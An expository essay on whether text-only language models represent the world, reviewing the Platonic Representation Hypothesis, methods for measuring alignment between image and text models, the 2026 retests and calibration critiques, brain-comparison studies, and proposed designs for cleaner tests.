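Suppose a town repaints its stop signs blue. A resident who has been blind from birth and still thinks they are red is mistaken about the signs, even without ever having seen either colour. But the resident can touch a sign, and may have learned the word from someone standing next to one. Chalmers knows of no person who has lacked every sense since birth, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. So no known human case shows whether words alone would be enough to have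 beliefs about the world.

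## Comparing image models and text models as a test

A text predictor has nothing to compare its text with, but researchers can compare a model trained only on text with one trained only on images. They give the models words and photographs for the same things and check whether both models represent the same things as similar. For example, the image model might represent photographs of dogs as similar to photographs of wolves and unlike photographs of buses, and the text model might do the same with the words. Pixels and tokens have nothing in common, so the signals can't explain such a match. One possible explanation is that the photographs and the text are about the same dogs, wolves and buses.

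This reasoning resembles the reasoning about seeing and touching the cup, except that here the two channels belong to separate systems. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) state without hedging that language models and image models learn from independent data, so "the only common source of bias is the world", and that any similarity must therefore arise because both model the world.

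### One reality behind images and text

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this idea to predict where AI models are heading. They propose that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They treat images and text as projections of one underlying world, which they call Z. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things.

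Other researchers had already suggested that all good networks might come to resemble one another. The Platonic hypothesis adds that what they share reflects the world. This is a separate claim, since networks could become alike for other reasons. Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge because few representations work for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

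They support the hypothesis with a derivation for an idealised world, in which one event follows another. Each event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either. One learner receives the images and another the sentences. Both are *contrastive learners*, which receive pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some picked at random, and learn to tell the two kinds of pair apart. To do this, a learner assigns each observation a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the pair's score, which training pushes towards:

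score(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

P(a) and P(b) are the frequencies of the two observations, and P(a, b) is how often they form a nearby pair. The logarithm, called *pointwise mutual information*, is zero if they occur together exactly as often as they would by chance.

Suppose a dog barks in 10 per cent of moments, a postman calls in 5 per cent, and the barking followed by the postman makes up 2 per cent of nearby pairs. A kettle also boils in 5 per cent of moments, but the barking followed by the kettle makes up only 0.1 per cent. Leaving out the constant, the scores are:

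dog and postman: ln [0.02 / (0.10 × 0.05)] = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

dog and kettle: ln [0.001 / (0.10 × 0.05)] = ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61

Each event has one image and one sentence, so two images occur together exactly as often as the corresponding events, and the same is true of two sentences. Both learners therefore have the same target scores, apart from the constant, although one is trained only on pixels and the other only on words.

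Real images and sentences don't match one to one. "A dog barked" fits thousands of photographs, and no photograph shows what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means. Huh and colleagues accept that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They suggest that otherwise models can align only as far as the two signals share information.

Also, the derivation's proof that suitable lists of numbers exist covers only worlds where different events never occur together more often than chance, which rules out the dog and the postman. Huh and colleagues call this condition somewhat strict but expect that others can relax it, since models could converge without reaching the exact scores. In addition, the derivation covers contrastive learners, not text predictors, although Karkada and colleagues' circle of months suggests that text predictors learn the same kind of statistics.

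Even if the whole derivation held, the learners would converge only on how often events occur together. That is the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, so an image model and a text model could agree perfectly and both lack information about causes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data align, but objects that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues' table of scores is a more definite end point for convergence, though they offer it as only one candidate.

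They also checked the idea on colours. They counted which colours occur close together in 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from small photographs, and arranged the colours accordingly. The result looked roughly like both the arrangement that people perceive and the one derived from language models' representations of 20 colour words.

### Measuring the match

An image model might describe an item with 1,000 numbers and a language model with 4,000, and no number in one list corresponds to a number in the other. Researchers therefore compare distances within each model. Huh and colleagues' measure, *mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap*, takes each item, finds its *k* closest neighbours in each model, and counts how many appear in both lists:

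score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Suppose k = 2 and each model places five items along a line. The image model puts the dog at 0, the wolf at 1, the sheep at 3, the kennel at 8 and the car at 10. The text model puts the kennel at 0, the dog at 2, the wolf at 5, the sheep at 9 and the car at 20.

| Item | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the text model | Share in common |
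| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | wolf, sheep | kennel, wolf | 1/2 |
| Wolf | dog, sheep | dog, sheep | 1 |
| Sheep | wolf, dog | wolf, dog | 1 |
| Kennel | car, sheep | dog, wolf | 0 |
| Car | kennel, sheep | sheep, wolf | 1/2 |

The score is (1/2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1/2) / 5 = 0.6, which is only a little above chance. Each list names two of only four other items, so two random lists would share one item on average and score 0.5. With more items, chance matters less. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, put the chance score at about 0.0098 for 1,024 items and k = 10.

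The measure compares only nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues first tried a measure that compares all the distances, and found only a very weak trend, even among image models. They argue that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but a high score on the nearest-neighbour measure doesn't show that two models agree on the overall layout.

### The original result

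In the 2024 experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to image models and the images' captions to language models of various sizes. They set k to 10, compared the layers of each image model with those of each language model, and kept the best score. They measured a language model's ability by how well it predicted 4 million tokens of web text.

The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the image models' arrangement of the images. The match was closest for CLIP, an image model trained to pair pictures with captions, but the trend also appeared with DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions.

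The highest score was about 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. This is about 16 times what chance would produce, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They tested only the models available at the time, on a small collection of images. Koepke and colleagues and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) have since retested the result.

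### Connecting an image model to a language model

Another way to test for a match is to feed one model's internal states into the other. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected image models to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They kept the models' weights unchanged and used captioned photographs to train a *linear map*, which turns the image model's numbers into weighted sums that GPT-J can take as input. If the two models organised things very differently, such a simple connection should fail.

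The researchers used three image models trained with different amounts of language. BEIT had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, a second model by assigning pictures to named categories, and CLIP from full captions. When the combined systems captioned pictures of 50 kinds of animal, they named the right animal 13 per cent of the time with BEIT, 43 per cent with the category-trained model and 59 per cent with CLIP. The figure was 0.4 per cent with an untrained image model, so the linear map alone could not explain these results.

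GPT-J made sensible mistakes with BEIT's input. The wrong animal it named most often shared about 62 per cent of its listed properties, such as stripes or claws, with the right one, about as many as with CLIP. But BEIT's input didn't help GPT-J answer questions about pictures. After four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7 per cent correctly with that input and 37.0 per cent with no picture. Image training alone produced a rough match with the language model, and most of the finer distinctions between kinds came with training on human labels.

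Li and colleagues allowed even less freedom in the connection between models. They represented each concept in an image model by averaging over many photographs, and in a language model by averaging over Wikipedia sentences that contained its name. They then looked for a rotation that would line up the two sets of representations. A rotation can turn or flip a set of points but can't stretch it, so it can't create similarities that aren't there. They fitted the rotation on 70 per cent of the concepts and tested it on the rest by checking whether the right name was among the 100 closest words, out of 79,059.

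In the best combination of an image model and a language model, from 14 of each, this happened for 64.1 per cent of the concepts. Random guessing, shuffled words, and a baseline that used only word length and frequency all stayed below 1 per cent. Larger language models did better. The best image model had learned from category labels, but one trained without labels still succeeded for more than half the concepts.

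Li and colleagues presented this result as a response to Bender and Koller, who had described another thought experiment besides the octopus. In it, a model learns from English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Li and colleagues think a simple rotation could supply the missing connection. But their own rotation depended on examples in which people had paired pictures with words, and the methods they tried without such pairs failed.

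### Matching without any pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, managed it for small sets. Their method uses only the distances within each model. Suppose an image model has three groups of photographs, P, Q and R, with these distances between them:

P to Q: 1, P to R: 5, Q to R: 4

A language model puts "cat" and "dog" 2 apart, "cat" and "aeroplane" 6 apart, and "dog" and "aeroplane" 5 apart. If P is "cat", Q is "dog" and R is "aeroplane", the squared differences add up to:

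(1 − 2)² + (5 − 6)² + (4 − 5)² = 3

Swapping "cat" and "dog" gives 5, and the other four assignments give 21 or more, so the method correctly picks the first assignment if P really holds the cats. It could not choose between the first assignment and the swap if the cats and dogs were equally far from everything else.

With ten categories, such as ships and frogs, a computer can try all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the words to them. DINOv2's arrangement led to the right word for 80 per cent of the categories in one collection of photographs and all of them in another. Chance would give 10 per cent. With larger sets, the matching worked only for selected categories, which the researchers chose by using the correct pairs to find those the models arranged most alike. When a program also grouped the photographs without labels, the best system classified 51.1 per cent of them correctly.

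### Comparing language models with brains

Brain recordings allow a third comparison, with a system that certainly sees. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. They gave a language model only the photographs' captions, then used the numbers it produced for each caption to predict how each small region of the brain had responded to the photograph. Across the higher visual areas, these predictions were about as accurate as predictions from other people's responses to the same photographs. Full captions gave better predictions than lists of the objects in the scene, so the match didn't depend only on naming objects.

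*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) found that text-only models also matched activity in the brain's visual network when people saw no picture. But in the language network, GloVe, a simple model built from counts of how often words occur together, matched activity better than more powerful text-only models did.

If brains and AI models both approach an accurate representation of the world, better AI models should resemble brains more. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that the evidence generally supports this, though not uniformly. In one of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed when they were compared with untrained models of the same size. Larger models produce longer lists of numbers from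 which to predict brain activity, which can improve the predictions even if the model has learned nothing. In another study, by Hosseini and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

### What else could produce a match

Li and colleagues claim that image models and text models have only the world in common, but this leaves out people. In each of these experiments, someone connected the images with the words.

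| Experiment | How people connected images and words |
| --- | --- |
| Huh and colleagues | Captions accompanied the Wikipedia images |
| Merullo and colleagues | Captions trained the linear map |
| Li and colleagues | People sorted photographs under names, and some of these pairs fitted the rotation |
| Schnaus and colleagues | People sorted photographs into named categories |
| Doerig and colleagues | Observers wrote captions for the photographs |

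A caption writer who sees a brown dog on a beach writes "a brown dog on a beach". A language model that receives this sentence receives part of what the writer saw, so its arrangement of sentences can match the image model's arrangement of images as long as it groups sentences with similar meanings. The two models then agree, but they aren't independent sources. Huh and colleagues' diagram allows for this, with an arrow from the image to the text.

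They also found that longer captions improved the match. They expected this because a longer caption carries more information about the world, but it also carries more of what the writer saw in that particular image. Captions written by machines have the same problem, because the machine is given the image too. These captions often predict brain responses better than people's captions do, according to *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026). Li and colleagues' sentences from Wikipedia are a better control, because the people who wrote them weren't describing the test photographs.

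People also choose the images. ImageNet, the collection behind many of these image models, takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. A model trained to sort photographs into those categories learns distinctions that English already makes, which helps explain why the label-trained models matched best. Models trained without the labels still learn from images that people selected, because people gathered the photographs as examples of nouns. A match could therefore reflect what people find worth naming and photographing. An image model trained on footage from cameras that nobody aimed would be a better test.

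Some of the match doesn't require a trained image model. Schnaus and colleagues found that both raw pixels and an untrained network matched the arrangement of captions better when each image had its own caption than when the captions were shuffled. They suggest that photographs of similar subjects often have similar colours, such as the green of the landscapes behind farm animals. Sheep do stand in green fields, so the colour reflects something real, but a system that has picked up only the colour hasn't learned to represent sheep. Trained networks scored higher, so the useful comparison is with an untrained network's score rather than with zero.

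The models may also match because engineers build them alike. Most are transformers, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available computer chips have favoured certain designs. A shared design can't explain the whole result, since it wouldn't determine which photograph belongs with which word, and Li and colleagues' shuffled words scored close to chance. Their best image model also wasn't a transformer. But a shared bias towards simple solutions could lead both models to the same choice where the data allow several. If an image model and a text model both represented the road between the towns as straight because that was the simplest layout that fitted the data, they would match each other perfectly even if the real road were a ring.

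## Retests of the convergence result and what they show about content

Huh and colleagues' highest score, about 0.16, came from only 1,024 images and their captions. That score could mean that image models and text models are moving towards one way of organising the world, or only that both separate broad categories such as dogs and buses. In 2026 several groups repeated the comparison with more items, or checked how high the scores would be for models with nothing in common.

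### Millions of items instead of a thousand

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items but searched for each item's nearest neighbours in much larger collections. They compared the image model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion weights. Among the ten nearest neighbours, the share the two models had in common fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both scores for the larger collection are low but still far above chance.

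A small collection overstates how well the models agree, because it offers few alternatives. Suppose it contains a red sports car, a lorry, and a thousand churches, birds and politicians. Both models will pick the lorry as the car's nearest neighbour, because nothing else resembles a car. If we add 100,000 other cars, the image model may pick one that faces the same way, while the text model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match.

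Agreement between any two models might fall when there are more items to choose from, so the researchers also compared models that receive the same kind of signal. On the same large collections, two image models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The fall therefore reflects a difference between images and text, not just a harder test.

The score for images and text stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew. That is about 10 neighbours out of 1,024 items, but 150,000 out of 15 million, and the 150,000 nearest neighbours of a sports car might include most kinds of vehicle. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

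The link between a language model's ability and its match with image models also depended on the choice of k. With a million items, better language models matched DINOv2 more closely at k = 1 per cent, but not at k = 10. Even in the original set-up, the trend levelled off for newer models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' own average did. On tests closer to next-word prediction, the old trend partly continued. The trend also levelled off among base models alone, so later training on human feedback doesn't explain it.

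The researchers also tested whether short captions explained the gap between image and text models, using machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions improved the match, but only up to 100 to 250 words. When the researchers ranked all pairs of items by similarity, the image and text models agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as well as two image models did. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent. This fits poorly with their claim that the gap is widest in fine detail, although the fall in shared neighbours supports the claim.

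### Scores from shuffled pairs

Bigger models can also score higher by accident. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, identifies two reasons. The first affects measures that use all the similarities between items, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), on which 1 is a perfect match. If two models produced nothing but unrelated bell-curve noise, it follows from their analysis that the expected CKA would be roughly:

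CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (n − 1)/d₁) × (1 + (n − 1)/d₂)]

Here *n* is the number of items, and d₁ and d₂ are how many numbers each model uses to describe an item. With 1,024 items and 1,000 numbers in each model, the score is about 0.49. If one of the models uses 4,000 numbers, the score rises to 0.63, although the models still have nothing in common. The effect is smaller in real models because their numbers are partly redundant.

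The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. A 12-layer image model and a 24-layer language model give 288 pairs of layers. An 80-layer language model raises that to 960, so a high score by chance is more likely.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by working out what the same procedure would produce if the images and captions did not belong together:

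1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, as before.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, use the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, then put the real score and all the shuffled scores in order. The score 95 per cent of the way up is the threshold. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
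4. Calculate the calibrated score, which is zero if the real score doesn't exceed the threshold:

calibrated score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Its calibrated score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A larger model has a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65, so its calibrated score is 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.14. The larger model matches better by raw score but worse by calibrated score.

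Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 combinations of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on how close they were. The researchers therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

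Koepke and colleagues interpret the result differently. They regard the "local" agreement that survived calibration as agreement about broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection. On that reading, the neighbour scores and the scores for the whole layout measured the same rough overlap.

Later work questions whether the important contrast is between local and global. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the *minimum spanning trees* of the two models. A minimum spanning tree joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length. After calibration, stronger models shared more of these links, which suggested that agreement extends across the whole collection. But the agreement weakened as the researchers required the links to have more similar lengths.

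Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image and language models they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared ones, so the tree mostly repeated the neighbour measure. They also found that calibrating the best score over all layers can set the threshold too high, because the highest shuffled score can come from layers other than those that really match. In one family of language models, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence of the whole layout remains an open question. So Gröger and colleagues showed that the original evidence for it was unreliable, but they did not rule it out.

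The original group has responded to these criticisms mostly in private. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Brbić says her team contacted the MIT researchers before publishing and found their response "very constructive". Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the four who proposed the hypothesis, for engaging openly with their disagreements. Neither account shows whether the group has changed its view.

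### Is language what the models converge on?

Measures such as CKA and neighbour overlap give the same score in both directions, so they can't show whether images are becoming more like language or the reverse. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, used a measure that depends on direction. It takes an item's neighbours in one model, finds those neighbours' neighbours in the other model, and checks whether the original item is among them. In the earlier example of five items, the dog's two nearest neighbours in the text model were the kennel and the wolf. The dog passed the check because it was one of the wolf's neighbours in the image model. The kennel failed because its neighbours in the text model were the dog and the wolf, and neither had the kennel as a neighbour in the image model.

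The researchers tested 58 models of images, language and three-dimensional scans. Round trips that began in a language model and returned through an image model succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent in the other direction. The difference was small but appeared in 530 of 638 pairs of models. They concluded that all models converge towards the structure of language.

Their own evidence supports a less dramatic explanation. With artificial data, they produced the same asymmetry just by packing the points in one space more tightly than in the other. Language models do pack their items tightly, perhaps because a caption leaves out most of what a picture contains. The gap also didn't depend on the size of the models. If image models were moving towards language as they improved, we would expect the gap to change with size. A constant gap only shows that the two kinds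 of model differ. The largest gap was between scans and images, with no language model involved.

### Similarity without training

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.864 between networks with random weights and 0.612 between trained networks. The researchers conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design, and that training makes them less similar.

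These scores are uncalibrated, and the models represent each problem with more numbers than there are problems, so the inflation that Gröger and colleagues found may account for some of the 0.864. It can't account for all of it, because the overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also higher in random networks (0.592) than in trained ones (0.435). A random network still mixes the words it receives, so problems with similar wording may end up with similar internal states in any such network.

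Trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics. If similarity came from representing reality correctly, we would expect the opposite. The models could have represented the hard problems in the same mistaken way, or represented only the wording of the problems. Either way, a high similarity score isn't a sign that the models are right.

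The comparison with random networks doesn't carry over directly to images and text. Two random language models receive the same sentence, but a random image model and a random language model share no signal.

### Changing what the models learn from

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) asked in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* which kind of training would make models converge. A *JEPA* (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar internal states to two related inputs, such as two captions of one scene. They proved that an image model and a text model trained this way will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. The proof assumes that every image or sentence fully determines the state of the world, that both models train on pairs related in the same way, and that the training has only one best solution apart from rotations.

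They treat next-token prediction as a weaker version of the same training, in which the two inputs are the opening of a document and its continuation. These share a writer and a style as well as a subject, so a text predictor uses part of its capacity for things no image contains. In their experiments, a network with 109 million weights learned from the texts that accompany 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 on the original 1,024 items, above the 0.154 of a general language model with 72 billion weights. On the same texts, next-token prediction needed about 42 times as many samples as training on pairs of captions to reach the same score. This suggests that a text predictor's low score partly reflects how it organises its knowledge, not only how much it has. However, all these texts were written to go with pictures, so the experiment doesn't separate what the world is like from what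 people say about photographs.

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the theorem's assumptions fail in the very case that motivates it. Suppose there are four equally common scenes, with a dog or a cat that is asleep or awake, and each model can describe a scene with one number. A text model might use 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, while an image model uses 1 for sleeping animals and −1 for waking ones. Each model gives the same number to any two observations of the same scene, so each has a perfect training score. Yet the two numbers are unrelated, and the only rotation available, changing the sign of one of them, doesn't help. The mean squared difference is 2 either way:

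(0² + 2² + 2² + 0²) / 4 = 2

The theorem still holds if the training pairs also connect different scenes in a way that favours one solution, and Balestriero and LeCun state this condition. But they concede that a caption shows only part of a photograph, so their experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs work better.

### From agreement to content

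The safest conclusion from these retests is that image models and text models agree on broad categories far more than they would if the captions had been shuffled. This agreement could come from the objects themselves, such as dogs and buses, or from people's choices about what to name and photograph. Both explanations predict the agreement, because the broad categories in these tests are ones for which people have common nouns.

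Suppose that writers class whales as fish, and that people label photographs of whales as fish. A text model and an image model trained on this material could agree perfectly because both had learned the same mistake. Even without the labels, an image model might place whales near sharks, because both have fins and appear in water. That similarity is real, but it doesn't make a whale a fish. So even when a match between the models comes from the world, we still have to find out which feature of the world produced it.

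Image models provide one clue about how human the shared structure is. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) broke down the similarities that 162 image models find between objects into separate dimensions. The dimensions that recurred across models depended more on concepts in the images than dimensions peculiar to one model did. Differences in design, training data and size did not explain which dimensions recurred. Models with more of these shared dimensions also better predicted people's judgements of similarity and the activity of a visual area in macaques. Macaques have no language, so language can't be the whole explanation for the resemblance. But their eyes are much like ours, and the comparison shows only that the models resemble primate vision.

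A shared arrangement can also fit more than one subject. In the earlier example of matching without pairs, an image model placed photographs of cats, dogs and aeroplanes in three groups, at distances of 1, 4 and 5 from one another. Three villages at kilometres 0, 1 and 5 of a road are the same distances apart. The distances alone don't rule out that the model's states represent the villages, but nobody would say they do, because photographs of cats, dogs and aeroplanes cause those states.

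*Reality and Practice* makes a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. The hypothesis's mathematics compares only relations between items, so the claim that models are approaching reality itself goes beyond the mathematics. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* draws instead on theories of what makes something a representation.

The convergence result suggests that the text model's internal arrangement resembles something outside the text. Structural theories also require that the model use this resemblance, which comparing two models can't show. A listener's brain can connect a bark and a brown shape in a single state, but in the convergence experiments the text model never responds to a photograph and the image model never responds to a word, so researchers make the connection from outside.

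A poor match is weak evidence against content too. A map of a city's bus routes and a map of its hills put different places close together, but both are about the city. When Koepke and colleagues' image model groups cars by the direction they face and the language model groups them by make, each may be tracking a fact about cars. The fall from 0.135 to 0.008 counts against a single shared representation of reality, but it doesn't show that the text model's states are only about words.

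### What a better test would need

To test whether two models track the world rather than people's way of dividing it, we need cases where the two divisions differ. Chiffchaffs and willow warblers are small birds that look almost identical, and the eighteenth-century naturalist Gilbert White told them apart by their songs. Suppose we train a text predictor only on writers who use one name for both birds but describe their songs and arrival dates. We then train a second model on unlabeled sound recordings. If both models sort the same individual birds into the same two groups, the writers' categories can't explain the match, because the writers had only one category for both birds.

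Nobody should aim the microphones, for the same reason that unaimed cameras would give a better test of image models. Researchers should also choose the items for comparison without regard to the result. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how similarly vision models represent a single image, and uses this to select images that raise or lower the similarity between vision and language models. Drawing a random sample in advance would prevent researchers from selecting items this way, even by accident.

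Writers would still have chosen what to report. To reduce their influence further, a program could turn instrument readings into sentences about events that no person has described, such as the movements of animals on the sea floor at night. People would still have decided which instruments to use, but the text about a particular animal would not depend on anyone's beliefs about that animal.

Data from sensors unlike ours would help to separate the influence of the world on models from the influence of human perception. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* for the part of the world that a creature can perceive, such as the heat that guides a tick. A model trained on infrared or on bats' echoes might group things in ways that no person would. If a text model shared some of that grouping, human eyesight would be a poor explanation for the similarity.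 Zhang and colleagues took a step in this direction with three-dimensional scans, but the objects they used already had descriptions in words.

Researchers would also have to intervene on the shared structure to find out whether the models use it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of language models in *Plato's Key*. They took one model's internal state at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it into another model, replacing that model's own state at "Germany". When asked for the capital of Germany, the second model could then answer "Paris". In tests of factual recall with 12 models, such transfers succeeded a median of 41 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when researchers inserted the model's own state for the other item. This is better evidence of a usable shared structure than any similarity score, but all the models had learned from text,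 so what they share could be the writers' beliefs.

With the birds, researchers could use some of the individuals to fit a rotation from the sound model's states to the text model's, then insert the sound model's state for a new bird into the text model. If the text model predicted the right arrival date, which no song recording contains, it would be using a distinction between the birds that both models had learned and no writer had made. If it failed, the reports might have contained too little information, so researchers would first need to check that a simple statistical method can separate the birds into two groups using the same reports.
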